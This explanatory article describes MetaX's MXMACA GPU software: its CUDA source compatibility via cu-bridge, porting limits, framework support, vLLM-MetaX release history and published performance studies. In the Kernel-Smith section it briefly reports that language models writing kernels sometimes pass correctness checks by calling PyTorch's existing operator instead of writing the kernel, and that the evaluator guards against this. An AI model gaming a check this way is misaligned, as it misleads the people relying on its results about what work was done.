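# MetaX's MXMACA software and CUDA compatibility in China

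## What MXMACA is and how it runs CUDA code

MXMACA, or MACA for short, is the software platform that the Shanghai chip company MetaX supplies with its graphics processing units (GPUs). It consists of a driver, a compiler, mathematical libraries and adapted versions of common artificial-intelligence frameworks. MetaX modelled the platform's programming interface on CUDA, Nvidia's GPU platform. The aim is to let developers recompile programs written for Nvidia hardware and run them on MetaX chips with little or no rewriting.

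### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

A GPU contains thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Programmers use them by writing kernels, which are functions that the GPU runs in many parallel threads, each on its own piece of the data. For example, an ordinary processor adds two lists of a million numbers by going through them in a loop, while a GPU can give each pair of numbers its own thread. GPUs became the standard hardware for AI because neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which can be split up in much the same way.

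CUDA, which Nvidia introduced in 2006, is the usual way to write kernels. It adds a few keywords to C++ and comes with a compiler, a large set of libraries and a runtime, which is the library that reserves GPU memory and starts kernels. According to MetaX's June 2025 stock-market listing prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*, CUDA has more than 6 million developers and more than 900 accelerated libraries and models.

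All of this makes it hard to switch away from Nvidia's hardware. A laboratory with years of CUDA code cannot simply plug in another maker's chip, however fast, because the code calls functions that the other chip's software may not have. Its engineers also know Nvidia's debugging tools and have learned what makes a kernel fast on Nvidia's chips. Together, these obstacles are known as CUDA lock-in. They also affect MetaX, which lists customers' habits and the work of adapting to established technical standards among the reasons it had not yet made a profit.

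US export controls made this a national concern for China. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department limited the performance and interconnect bandwidth of chips that companies may sell to China without a licence, and it tightened those limits a year later. Chinese AI developers can no longer count on buying the hardware their software was written for.

MetaX argues that a Chinese chip designer should build its own software and keep it compatible with CUDA, so that customers can switch easily now and depend less on foreign hardware later. A designer that builds an entirely new programming platform has to wait for developers to learn it.

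### MetaX and its chips

Chen Weiliang, Peng Li and Yang Jian, all former employees of the American chip company AMD, founded MetaX in September 2020. MetaX designs chips and pays other firms to manufacture them. Its shares began trading in Shanghai on 17 December 2025 and rose 693% that day.

The C series, which MetaX sells for training and running AI models, matters most here. The C500 came out in 2023 and went into mass production in February 2024. It has 64 gigabytes of memory and seven ports for MetaXLink, MetaX's own connection between GPUs, which can link up to 64 cards. The C550 has the same amount of memory and more computing power. MetaX designed the C600 for a Chinese supply chain and sent the design for manufacture in October 2024, but the chip was still in development when the company filed its prospectus. The C500 series brought in 97% of MetaX's core revenue in 2024.

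MetaX's chips do not share Nvidia's instruction set, the elementary commands that a processor can carry out. They use MetaX's own, called XCORE. The C500 and C550 use version 1.0. The C600 uses version 1.5, which adds instructions for FP8, an eight-bit number format that lets a chip do more arithmetic per second at lower precision. None of these chips can run Nvidia machine code, so programs have to be translated, which MXMACA does at the level of source code.

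### The layers of the stack

MetaX divides MXMACA into four layers, from bottom to top: drivers, programming languages and compilers, libraries, and applications and frameworks. Each has a close counterpart in Nvidia's software. The table lists the runtime separately because CUDA programs call it directly.

| Part of MXMACA | What it does | Nvidia's counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver and management tools | Give programs access to the GPU and its memory; support debugging, profiling and virtual machines | GPU driver and CUDA driver API |
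| Runtime, with function names that begin with `mc` | Reserves memory, copies data, starts kernels | CUDA runtime, with names that begin with `cuda` |
| MXCC | Compiles kernels into XCORE machine code | NVCC |
| mcBLAS and mcDNN | Supply ready-made matrix and neural-network operations | cuBLAS and cuDNN |
| MCCL | Moves data between GPUs that work on one job | NCCL |
| Ports of PyTorch, PaddlePaddle, vLLM and others | Let users build, train and serve models | The CUDA versions of the same frameworks |

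Most programmers never directly call the driver API, the lowest level of Nvidia's stack. *附录L*, an appendix to the Chinese edition of Nvidia's CUDA programming guide, describes it as a set of functions with the prefix `cu` that operate on handles (opaque references) to devices, loaded modules and kernels. The runtime wraps these steps in simpler calls. A chip company that wants to support existing CUDA programs has to provide both levels, because some software, especially frameworks and compilers, calls the driver API directly.

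MetaX's compiler is more like Nvidia's than its separate instruction set might suggest. According to Nvidia's *CUDA LLVM Compiler*, NVCC builds on LLVM, an open-source collection of compiler components. In LLVM, a front end turns the programmer's language into a neutral intermediate form, and a back end turns that form into machine code for one kind of processor. A new device needs a new back end, but the earlier stages can stay largely unchanged. MetaX evidently took this approach, since its compiler tools are in a directory named `mxgpu_llvm`.

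MetaX also offers its own dialects of C++ and Fortran for programming its GPUs directly. The C++ dialect is very close to CUDA. It keeps the CUDA names of even fairly specialised functions, such as `__shfl_down_sync`, which lets a thread read a value from a neighbouring thread without going through memory.

### One program from source to execution

Vector addition is the customary first program in CUDA. The kernel looks like this:

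```
__global__ void add(const float *a, const float *b, float *c, int n) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n) c[i] = a[i] + b[i];
}
```

The keyword `__global__` marks the function as a kernel. CUDA arranges threads in blocks, and the second line works out from the block number and the position within the block which element the thread should handle. The rest of the program runs on the ordinary processor. It reserves GPU memory, copies the two input lists over, starts the kernel and copies the result back:

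```
cudaMalloc(&d_a, bytes);        // likewise for d_b and d_c
cudaMemcpy(d_a, a, bytes, cudaMemcpyHostToDevice);   // likewise for b
add<<<(n + 255) / 256, 256>>>(d_a, d_b, d_c, n);
cudaMemcpy(c, d_c, bytes, cudaMemcpyDeviceToHost);
```

With a million elements and 256 threads per block, the third line starts 3,907 blocks, or 1,000,192 threads. In the last 192 threads, `i` is too large, so they do nothing.

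On an Nvidia machine, the developer would now call NVCC, either directly or through a build system, which is a program that works out what to compile and in what order. Build systems have to find the CUDA toolkit first, and many read its location from the environment variable `CUDA_PATH`. MetaX's tool cu-bridge stands in for Nvidia's toolkit, so the developer only has to set `CUDA_PATH` to cu-bridge's location.

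The build instructions for vLLM-MetaX, a plug-in that lets the model-serving program vLLM run on MetaX GPUs, show the settings in practice. They are for systems with MXMACA in `/opt/maca`. They set `CUDA_PATH` to a folder named `CUDA_DIR` inside a `cu-bridge` directory, and `CUCC_PATH` to cu-bridge's own tools. They then put the directories of MetaX's compiler and of cu-bridge at the front of `PATH`, the list of places where the system looks for programs. The system takes the first match, so MetaX's tools come first even if Nvidia's compiler is also on the machine.

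The build uses cu-bridge's substitutes for the CUDA compiler and for CUDA's header files, which declare the available functions. The substitutes map the CUDA names in the source to the corresponding MACA functions, such as `cudaMalloc` to `mcMalloc` and `cudaMemcpy` to `mcMemcpy`, without changing the developer's file. The kernel itself needs almost no redirection, since `__global__`, `blockIdx` and the triple angle brackets mean the same thing in MetaX's dialect of C++.

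MXCC then separates the program into its two halves. It compiles the part for the ordinary processor as normal C++. It translates the kernel into LLVM's intermediate form, which MetaX's back end turns into XCORE instructions, and packs these into the finished program file. When the user starts the program, the MACA runtime reserves the memory and passes the machine code to the driver, which sends it to the GPU, and the GPU runs the million additions. None of Nvidia's software is used at this stage. No translation happens while the program runs, so using cu-bridge should not in itself slow the program much. How well MetaX's machine code performs compared with Nvidia's has to be measured.

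### Source compatibility and binary compatibility

The example shows source compatibility, which means that existing source code works after it is recompiled for the new chip. Binary compatibility would go further, letting a program already compiled for an Nvidia GPU run unchanged on a MetaX GPU, without the source code. MXMACA offers only source compatibility. MetaX describes MXMACA as compatible with CUDA at the level of the API, the set of functions that programmers call in their source code.

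Binary compatibility is hard to get even within one company's products. According to LLVM's documentation, a developer building a CUDA program with its compiler names a target, such as `sm_80` for one Nvidia generation, and receives machine code for that target. To keep the program usable on later Nvidia GPUs, the developer must also request PTX, Nvidia's intermediate assembly language. Nvidia's driver can turn PTX into machine code for a newer chip when the program starts. A rival could in principle write a driver that does the same for its own chip. But it would have to keep up with a language that Nvidia controls, and Nvidia's licence terms restrict translating its compiled output for other makers' hardware.

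The distinction matters in everyday use because much AI software is distributed in compiled form. Someone who installs a Python package with one command usually downloads machine code for Nvidia GPUs. Alibaba has the same problem with the Zhenwu 810E, an AI chip of its own that it sells access to. *PPU编程指南 (v1.4)*, Alibaba Cloud's programming guide for the chip, describes the software as fully compatible with CUDA and says developers can compile CUDA code for it directly, but tells them not to install packages that contain precompiled GPU binaries, since these can cause unexpected errors. MetaX users similarly need either a package that MetaX has built or the source code and the time to build it.

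### What does not carry over automatically

Recompiling works well for a program like the vector addition above, which uses only the common core of CUDA. Problems arise with code that goes beyond this core, as the fastest AI code often does.

PTX is one such case. Programmers who want a particular Nvidia instruction can write a line of PTX in their C++ code. Because MXCC produces XCORE instructions, it has to recognise that line and find an equivalent, or a person has to rewrite it. MetaX's contributions to *PaddleCustomDevice*, the code that connects the Chinese framework PaddlePaddle to various makers' chips, include a fix labelled "asm" (the usual abbreviation for assembly code), a patch for a sampling routine, and special option settings for MXCC. The label suggests that embedded assembly needed fixing by hand, but this is thin evidence and doesn't show how much PTX the compiler can handle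 without help.

MetaX can't recompile Nvidia's closed libraries, such as cuBLAS and cuDNN, because Nvidia distributes them only as compiled files. It has to write its own versions, mcBLAS and mcDNN, and match every function that customers use, including the options and the handling of edge cases. Porting is much easier where Nvidia publishes the source, as it does for Thrust, a library of sorting, searching and similar routines. MetaX's sample programs include one that uses Thrust. A customer's program fails to build if it calls a function that MetaX doesn't provide, so missing functions are easy to notice.

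Kernels tuned to Nvidia's hardware can fail less visibly. Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and many kernels depend on that number, for instance when adding up results across a group. On a chip with a different group size, such a kernel may compile without errors but return a wrong sum. Other kernels are written for a certain amount of fast on-chip memory or arrange their data to suit Nvidia's matrix units. These may give correct results but run slowly.

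Important kernels often need more work after they are recompiled. vLLM-MetaX takes its production kernels from mcoplib, a separate library of precompiled operators. The project also keeps a folder of kernel source code, which developers can build by changing a setting, but its maintainers do not guarantee that the folder matches mcoplib. They warn that both correctness and performance may differ, and tell users to stay with mcoplib for production. Users of the finished product therefore depend on operators that somebody has to maintain specifically for MetaX chips, though the kernels in mcoplib may still be close to the CUDA originals.

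Finally, Nvidia keeps adding to CUDA. CUDA 13.1 introduced CUDA Tile, which lets programmers write kernels as operations on blocks of an array, called tiles, while the compiler handles the individual threads. It first supported only Python, and version 13.3 added C++. The compiler also handles the use of matrix units and other specialized parts of Nvidia's chips, and it works from a new intermediate format, CUDA Tile IR. A compatible platform cannot use CUDA Tile until its maker adds support for that format. MetaX can copy an interface only after Nvidia publishes it, so its support for new features starts later. If many developers adopt CUDA Tile, the amount of code that MXMACA cannot yet accept will grow.

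### PyTorch and Triton

Most people who work with AI models write Python code for a framework, usually PyTorch, and the framework chooses the CUDA kernels, so they never write one themselves. *国产 AI 芯片软件生态白皮书*, a white paper on the software of Chinese AI chips, describes how Nvidia's stack runs such code. PyTorch matches each operation in the model with an implementation in a library such as cuDNN or cuBLAS and converts the data format where necessary. The compiler and the lower layers of the stack then handle the rest.

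MetaX can therefore replace everything underneath. Its version of PyTorch keeps the name `cuda` for MetaX GPUs, so `torch.cuda.is_available()` returns `True`, and creating an array with `device="cuda"` puts it in the C500's memory. When a script adds two such arrays, PyTorch starts a MetaX kernel. The script needs no edits, but the user must install MetaX's build of PyTorch because the standard one contains Nvidia binaries.

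This works as long as the script stays within PyTorch. Many projects add packages with their own CUDA kernels, for example for a faster form of attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. Those packages have to go through cu-bridge or come ready-made from MetaX, which can cause difficulties with PTX and tuned kernels.

Triton avoids CUDA altogether. It is an open-source, Python-based language for writing GPU kernels, and like CUDA Tile, it has the programmer work with blocks of data. A vector addition in Triton might process 1,024 elements per block, so a million elements take 977 blocks. When the program runs, the Triton compiler decides how to spread each block over the chip's threads, and it uses a back end specific to the hardware maker for the last steps. MetaX supplies one for its GPUs. The same kernel source can then become PTX on one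 machine and XCORE instructions on another, and no one has to imitate CUDA's function names.

Supporting Triton reduces dependence on Nvidia more than CUDA compatibility does, because Nvidia does not define the Triton language. But it helps only with code written in Triton, and that code can still depend on one maker's chips. Programmers choose block sizes by testing them on the GPU they have, which has mostly been Nvidia's. Triton also lets them insert assembly code into a kernel, and a kernel that contains PTX needs the same rewriting for a MetaX chip as its CUDA equivalent.

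## How fast ported code runs in published tests

Code that compiles for a MetaX GPU may still run slowly. Most of the detailed public figures on its speed come from two studies, both co-written by MetaX employees. In one, researchers trained whole language models on the C550 and compared it with Nvidia GPUs. In the other, language models rewrote single operators as MACA kernels.

### Training SpikingBrain on the C550

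*SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, September 2025, later revised) describes the training of two language models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, on hundreds of C550 GPUs. The team, led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They replaced most or all of its attention with types that need less computation, then trained the result on about 150 billion more tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

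Standard attention relates each token to all earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, and sliding-window attention relates each token only to the last few thousand. The 7B model alternates between linear and sliding-window attention, and the paper lists adapting operators for this mixture among the main difficulties of working with MetaX hardware.

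The team ported the operators in two ways, using Triton for the linear-attention operators. For these, it reorganised the code to use the C550's registers better, searched for block sizes that suited the chip, and arranged the data to fit its cache.

On the other route, from CUDA to MACA, the team first redirected CUDA calls in the usual way. They then used profiling tools to time each operator and found bottlenecks in long-sequence attention (the softmax, the exponentials and sums, and the accumulation of dot products) and in some normalisation steps. They rewrote these operators in native MACA code to use the chip's matrix units, and replaced basic operators with versions from MetaX's libraries, such as mcFlashInfer2.

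Pan and colleagues write that in most cases users don't need to make extensive code changes, but they don't report how long the rewriting took. Their speeds come from a tuned port, so a customer who only recompiles should probably expect lower ones.

### What an MFU of 23.4% means

While training the 7B model, each C550 processed 1,558 tokens per second, at an MFU of 23.4%. On a cluster of Nvidia A800s with the same division of work, the authors measured 25.8%. MFU stands for model FLOPs utilization, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a model's training uses:

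MFU = (tokens per second per GPU × operations per token) ÷ (peak operations per second of one GPU)

By the usual estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which makes the prediction, takes two (a multiplication and an addition), and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes four. A 7B model therefore needs about 42 billion operations per token, so training it at 1,558 tokens per second takes 65.4 trillion operations per second (65.4 TFLOPS).

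Pan and colleagues don't state their formula or the peak they assumed, but 65.4 divided by 0.234 is about 280 TFLOPS. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same peak for the C500 chip in its OAM form, a module for servers with several GPUs. Pan and colleagues therefore probably used this formula or something close to it.

Chips with similar MFU can run at different speeds, because each chip's MFU is relative to its own peak. The A800 is a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between GPUs. EvoKernel's specification sheet, *NVIDIA A100 SXM4 80GB*, lists the A100's peak as 312 TFLOPS. At that peak, the A800's MFU of 25.8% comes to 80.5 TFLOPS, or about 1,917 tokens per second. The C550 reached 91% of the A800's MFU but only about 81% of its speed. The speed gap would be much larger with a faster chip,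 since a GPU with a peak of 1,000 TFLOPS would process about 5,570 tokens per second at the C550's MFU of 23.4%.

On both chips roughly three quarters of the arithmetic capacity went unused, so the A800 run may not have been especially well tuned either. The test was also fairly small, with eight copies of the model, each split over four stages, which apparently makes 32 GPUs. The paper doesn't give an MFU for the 76B model or for the larger clusters used for long-context training.

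Software limited the C550's speed to some extent. Because of incompatibilities in MetaX's stack at the time, the team had to adapt Megatron, the framework they used for the 76B model, to older versions of PyTorch and Triton. To keep training stable, they also used smaller Triton blocks and limited the automatic search for good settings, which they acknowledge slowed training. MetaX has since updated at least its PyTorch support. In an undated Q&A on GitLink, a Chinese code-hosting site, the organisers of a contest for tuning operators on MetaX GPUs specify PyTorch 2.8.0 with MACA 3.7.1.5. How much faster SpikingBrain would train on the newer versions is unknown.

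The paper reports more than two weeks of training without interruption. It also reports low GPU utilisation and occasional deadlocks and out-of-memory errors when the authors split long sequences across several servers. They fixed these problems by making the GPUs wait for one another after each exchange of data. They attribute the problems to a build-up of queued operations and uneven load between servers, so MXMACA may not have been at fault.

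### The C550 against the A100

In an appendix, Pan and colleagues compare a C550 with an A100, using the same implementation on both. They timed the forward pass of the whole 7B model on a single sequence, then timed a block containing both kinds of attention, with the total fixed at 65,536 tokens. The table gives the block timings as relative speeds.

| What they timed | Sequences × tokens in each | C550 speed (A100 = 1) |
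| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole model | 1 × 1,024 | 0.77 |
| Whole model | 1 × 4,096 | 0.87 |
| Whole model | 1 × 16,384 | 0.93 |
| Hybrid block | 16 × 4,096 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid block | 4 × 16,384 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid block | 1 × 65,536 | 1.00 |

The C550 is up to 23% slower than the A100 in one test and within 2% of it in the other because the amount of work differs. A single short sequence doesn't use a large GPU's full capacity, and fixed overhead, such as the time to start each kernel, makes up more of the total time. This evidently slows the C550 more than the A100. The gap shrinks as the sequence gets longer and almost disappears at 65,536 tokens. The whole model also contains parts that the block test leaves out, such as the output layer.

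The near-tie in the block test is an average of quite different results for individual components. On the C550, the feed-forward layers, which consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, took about 6% less time than on the A100, and normalisation took about 3% less. Sliding-window attention took between 6% less and 4% more time. Linear attention took 55% longer with 16 sequences of 4,096 tokens and 24% longer with one sequence of 65,536. These differences are consistent with the near-tie if linear attention accounts for only about an eighth of the block's time. A model that relied on it more heavily would run noticeably slower on the C550 than on the A100.

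Linear attention was also ported through Triton, where the team had to use an old version and small blocks. The authors don't test whether this explains the gap, but it seems a likely cause. If so, the project's most portable code was also the slowest relative to Nvidia, while the operators that engineers had rewritten or replaced for MetaX's chips ran at comparable speeds.

The reported time for the block, about 7,000 milliseconds, is oddly long. At the speeds in the team's other test, an A100 would need only about 5,000 milliseconds to run the same number of tokens through the entire model. Either the unit is wrong or the timing covers repeated runs or additional work. The ratios should still hold if the team measured both chips in the same way.

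The study's best-known result is a more than hundredfold reduction in the wait for the first word of output on very long texts. The team measured it on Nvidia H100s, so it doesn't show how MetaX hardware performs, and they had to extrapolate the time for the ordinary model they compared against. They also compared two models on the same MetaX chip, the C550, running both in vLLM. SpikingBrain-7B took 12.0 seconds to process a 128,000-token input and write 128 tokens, while Qwen2.5-7B took 45.1 seconds.

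### Language models as kernel writers

*Kernel-Smith* (Du, Ge and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system for automating the work of rewriting operators to run fast on MetaX's chips. The team built it at Shanghai AI Laboratory together with MetaX. The system keeps a collection of candidate kernels. In each round, a language model receives the original operator, along with some of the fastest and some of the most varied candidates so far, and writes a new version. An evaluator compiles it, compares its output with the reference and times it. The results, including any error messages, go into the next prompt.

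To keep timing errors from misleading the search, the evaluator warms up the GPU, repeats each measurement and discards outliers, which keeps variation within 1%. The evaluator also checks that the new kernel runs, because language models sometimes pass the test by calling PyTorch's existing operator instead.

For the MetaX test, the authors gave the models 45 operators in CUDA and asked for fast MACA versions. They ran 40 rounds per model on Nvidia hardware but describe the MetaX procedure only as "similar", so the number of rounds may have been different. The table gives average speedups for two of the general-purpose models.

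| Operator group | Operators | Examples | DeepSeek-V3.2-think | Qwen3-235B-2507-think |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | 15 | ReLU, softmax | 10.09 | 9.03 |
| Normalisation | 8 | BatchNorm, GroupNorm | 6.06 | 7.03 |
| Reduction and aggregation | 17 | Pooling, sum | 8.60 | 17.44 |
| Loss functions | 5 | Cross-entropy, mean squared error | 2.89 | 5.67 |
| All | 45 | | 8.01 | 11.48 |

All of Qwen3's kernels were correct, as were 97.8% of DeepSeek's, which failed on one operator. The researchers also trained two models for the task. Kernel-Smith-MACA-30B had a higher average speedup than Qwen3 and DeepSeek, which are both much larger, and Kernel-Smith-MACA-235B's was higher still.

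The baseline for these speedups was weak. A language model wrote the CUDA versions, which were checked only for correctness, and the new kernels were not compared with mcDNN or any other tuned library. The average speedup of 11.48 therefore shows only that the new kernels are much faster than plain CUDA code, and a large gain over such code would probably be possible on an Nvidia GPU too. On Nvidia hardware, the same Qwen3 model averaged a speedup of only 2.20 over PyTorch's standard operators. The tasks also differed, so the baseline may not explain the whole difference.

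*A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026), on a different AI accelerator, illustrates how much a speedup depends on the starting point. Its three original kernels took 4.6, 14.0 and 21.3 times as long as the hardware's theoretical minimum, and after optimization all three took between 1.11 and 1.25 times the minimum. The kernel with the largest speedup was the one that started furthest from its minimum.

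The way Du and colleagues average their results makes them even harder to interpret. They score every speedup below one as zero. In the reduction group, 12 of Qwen3's 17 kernels were faster than the baseline, so those 12 must have averaged about 25 times its speed to produce a group mean of 17.44. A few extreme cases can dominate such a mean. *AdaExplore* (2026), which describes a similar system for Triton, caps each speedup at 10 for this reason.

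If two operators each take one second, and a model makes one 20 times faster and the other half as fast, the average speedup by Kernel-Smith's method is 10, even though the total time rises from 2 seconds to 2.05. For at least one task in the MetaX tuning contest, the organisers avoid this problem by adding up the running time over all 109 test cases before calculating the speedup.

The result is also limited because none of the four groups includes matrix multiplication or complete attention operators, which take up most of the time in a language model. Speeding up a minor kernel can have little effect on the whole system. On Nvidia H200s, Du and colleagues sped up a routine in the serving program SGLang by a factor of 4.78, but the full system's response time fell by less than 1% in most of their tests. They have not published a comparable test on MetaX hardware. *FastKernels* (2026) presents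 a stricter benchmark, in which generated kernels have to replace production kernels inside complete models and earn no credit for speed if the model's output is wrong.

Outsiders cannot easily repeat the experiment because the developers don't currently plan to release the model weights or the search system's code, according to Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Kernel-Smith* project page. They do intend to share generated kernels and benchmarks. *Kernel-Smith* still shows that language models can translate simple CUDA operators into correct MACA kernels almost every time, at least when they have a working original and can test their attempts.

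### Measurements from outside MetaX

There is little outside evidence. Li and colleagues at KunlunMeta, a Shanghai company whose mixed cluster includes two servers with eight C500s each, wanted a unit for billing computing time across different makers' chips, so they compared ratings calibrated on real systems with ratings projected from datasheets. The two ratings differed by 30.9% for the C500, 31.1% for Huawei's Ascend 910B and 74.2% for AMD's MI300X. These gaps are a good reason not to infer a chip's speed from its published peak. But the rating combines several hardware properties into one number, and they did not test ported CUDA programs or try to separate the effect of MXMACA from that of the chip.

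There appear to be no comparable outside measurements of the C550 or C600. The most recent Nvidia chip in the direct comparisons is the A100, from 2020. It supports neither FP8 nor the smaller FP4 format, which Nvidia's current chips use to process more tokens per second. In SemiAnalysis' independent benchmark *DeepSeek R1 · GPU 对比*, Nvidia's GB300 produces 11,871 tokens per second per GPU in FP4 while serving each user at 72 tokens per second. Under different test conditions, Nvidia reports about 2.49 million tokens per second for the same model on 288 GB300s, or roughly 8,660 per GPU.

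The SpikingBrain figures can't be compared with these because they come from a much smaller model and mostly from training. A C550 that roughly matches an A100 is probably much slower than a GB300, but measuring the gap would require testing both chips on the same model, with the same precision and response time.

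## Which frameworks and models it supports, and how developers have received it

On 3 August 2026 MetaX announced that MXMACA works with more than 40 AI frameworks and that more than 500 models run stably on it. IT之家's report on the announcement, *沐曦曦云C系列GPU实现Day 0适配MiniMax H3多模态生成模型* (2026), lists PyTorch, TensorFlow, vLLM and SGLang among the frameworks.

In its report for the first half of the year, *2026年半年度报告* (2026), MetaX counts more than 1,000 natively adapted models and more than 6,000 CUDA applications. It doesn't explain why these numbers are larger than the August figure. "Running stably" may be a stricter test than "adapted", or MetaX may count each size of a model separately in one figure and not in the other. It gives no criteria for either term, so the counts are only a rough guide to how much the software supports. The report names 11 of the models, including DeepSeek-V4,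 Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and GLM-5, all from Chinese developers.

### What "support" means

A framework can run on MetaX GPUs in three ways, and they differ mainly in who has to keep the code working.

MetaX can adapt a framework's source code, compile it and distribute its own build, as it does for PyTorch. Users then have to wait for MetaX to repeat this for each new version.

MetaX supports vLLM through a plugin, which adds the MetaX-specific parts without changing the original framework. It does the same for vLLM-Omni, a related project for models that handle images and sound as well as text. The developers of vLLM-Omni MetaX argue that support for the chips should stay with MetaX's own software and not become a modified copy inside the original project.

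Some projects accept MetaX code into their own repositories. LMDeploy, a program for serving language models, includes code for the C500. Its *沐曦C500* guide says that using it is almost the same as on an Nvidia GPU, except that the user sets `device_type="maca"`. PaddlePaddle likewise keeps MetaX's code alongside that of other chipmakers. This arrangement usually lasts longest because people who change the framework can see the MetaX code and avoid breaking it, although they still need MetaX hardware to test it.

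MetaX doesn't say how many of its 40 frameworks fall into each group.

### Day 0 adaptation

The August announcement was mainly about H3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax that generates several kinds of media. MetaX said its C-series GPUs had achieved "Day 0" adaptation, meaning the model ran on them by the day of its release.

A new model is usually a new arrangement of familiar operators with new weights. If the framework and those operators already run on MetaX GPUs, engineers mostly have to load the weights, compare the output with a reference and speed up the slowest parts. A new form of attention or a new number format takes longer because it needs new kernels. Day 0 adaptation, which means supporting a model on the day it is released, also generally requires access to the model's code or weights before the public gets them, so it depends on the model's developer as well as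 on the chip's software.

The announcement shows that MetaX got H3 running on a C-series chip, but not how well it runs. MetaX didn't say which chip it used, give any speeds, or compare H3's output with that on an Nvidia GPU.

### How closely vLLM-MetaX follows vLLM

vLLM-MetaX allows a better check, because its code and release history are public. It is also an important case, since many companies serve their models through vLLM.

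vLLM has a plugin interface for hardware makers. A developer who builds everything from source first installs vLLM for an "empty" device, as vLLM-MetaX's installation guide explains. This leaves out the compiled Nvidia kernels but keeps the Python code that queues requests and defines the models. The developer then adds the plugin, with further packages from MetaX's own server. When vLLM starts, it looks for installed plugins and runs a check in each one for the matching hardware. If the check finds a MetaX GPU, the plugin supplies the parts that depend on the chip, such as memory management and attention, and takes its kernels from mcoplib.

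Each plugin release has the same number as the vLLM version it works with. The table combines announcements from the vLLM-MetaX repository (2025) with MACA versions from vLLM-MetaX's *Quickstart*.

| Announced | Plugin and vLLM version | MACA version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | 0.10.2 | 3.2.1 |
| January 2026 | 0.11.2 and 0.12.0 | 3.3.0 |
| February 2026 | 0.13.0 | 3.3.0 |
| March 2026 | 0.14.0, 0.15.0 and 0.17.0 | 3.5.3 |
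| April 2026 | 0.18.0 | 3.5.3 |
| May 2026 | 0.19.0 | 3.5.3 |
| June 2026 | 0.20.0 | 3.7.0 |

The maintainers skipped 0.16.0 and released 0.21.0 some time after 10 June. Ten releases in about seven months is a good pace for a plugin of this kind. The team seems to have been catching up in March, when it made three of them.

The plugin was still behind vLLM in the spring. On 29 May the maintainers were already adapting their development code to vLLM 0.22.0, but their newest finished release was 0.19.0. The release of 0.20.0 in early June cut the gap from three versions to two. The maintainers had released a new version about every three weeks since November, so if vLLM moved at a similar pace, the plugin was roughly six to nine weeks behind.

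The time from first code to release also varies. The team added support for vLLM 0.17.0 on 17 March and announced the release the same month, at most two weeks later. It had started work on vLLM 0.11.1 by 14 November but didn't announce 0.11.2 until January, at least 48 days later.

MetaX can offer Day 0 adaptation for an important model through a special build, even if the regular plugin arrives several weeks later. But customers who want a less prominent model or a new vLLM feature may have to wait. They can instead use the plugin's main development branch, which follows the latest vLLM code, though the maintainers don't guarantee that it works.

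The change log also shows that in May 2026 a developer fixed a kernel that exceeded the limit on shared memory, the fast on-chip memory that the threads of a block share. The same month, the team updated its DeepSeek-V4 code, including the file that controls what the compiler builds, so supporting that model apparently required more than new weights.

### Containers and overwritten packages

MetaX recommends that users run the plugin from its container images, which package it with the other software it needs. As of June 2026, the maintainers officially supported only these images, although developers could build from source. They test each release with one line of MACA versions and warn that other combinations may cause unexpected errors. Moving from plugin 0.13.0 to 0.14.0, for example, also means moving from MACA 3.3.0 to 3.5.3.

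The images make it easy to get started, but difficulties begin when users add other software, because Python's installer, pip, normally fetches the Nvidia versions. For example, the requirements list for siiRL, an open-source reinforcement learning framework, includes vLLM and Ray, a program that distributes work over several machines. SiiRL's *MetaX(沐曦) GPU* tells users not to install siiRL with the usual `pip install siirl`, since this causes conflicts. It advises them to download the source and remove vLLM and Ray from the list, because pip may otherwise overwrite the versions adapted for MetaX.

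MinerU's *METAX*, a guide to running the document-reading tool MinerU on the C500, contains similar advice. Users have to install MinerU without its dependencies, because some require CUDA packages, and then add the rest from a separate list. They have to install a page-layout package the same way, because it would otherwise bring in the CUDA version of PyTorch.

The MinerU guide also describes a more serious problem. One of MetaX's PyTorch images enabled `TORCH_ALLOW_TF32_CUBLAS_OVERRIDE` by default, which caused one of MinerU's modes to give wrong results. This setting lets PyTorch use TF32, a number format that speeds up matrix multiplication by keeping fewer digits. Users can fix the problem with one command.

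None of this requires users to rewrite CUDA code, so it doesn't contradict MetaX's claim about easy migration. But users moving to MetaX also have to manage packages, and that can go wrong even when every kernel compiles.

### What people outside MetaX report

There is little independent testimony from developers. The SpikingBrain researchers described their port in detail, but MetaX employees were among the authors. MinerU and LMDeploy both come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which built Kernel-Smith with MetaX. The two projects' guides are useful evidence of what works, but they contain instructions rather than assessments of the software.

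The fullest outside account is *Debugging MetaX MCCL Performance Issues*, published in December 2025 by an engineer who uses the name wangzheng422. It describes a cluster of two servers with eight C500s each. A model ran as expected on one server, but throughput was almost ten times lower when it ran across both.

In low-level tests, the network carried about 392 gigabits per second, close to its rated 400, so it was not at fault. But MCCL, the MetaX library that moves data between GPUs, averaged only 4.57 gigabytes per second in its own benchmark. The engineer got stuck here and needed help from MetaX's support staff to find the cause.

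MCCL checks for a system file to see whether a GPU can send data directly to the network card. The driver for the servers' Nvidia network cards normally creates this file, but a change in Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel had prevented that, so MCCL sent everything through the servers' main memory instead. When the engineer went back to an older kernel, the average transfer speed rose to 24.38 gigabytes per second, more than five times the earlier speed.

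Red Hat's change set off the problem, so MXMACA is not solely to blame, and MetaX's support team handled it quite well. Still, the fault took a long search and a kernel downgrade to resolve. Nvidia has many more users, so even if a smaller platform's code is equally good, a given problem is more likely to have already been solved and documented on Nvidia's.

The same engineer writes in *Onboarding Metax GPU on OpenShift 4.18* that the hardware "performs well" on standard Red Hat Enterprise Linux, but gives no measurements. To use the GPUs on OpenShift, Red Hat's system for running containers on a cluster, the engineer had to build a custom operating-system image containing MetaX's drivers.

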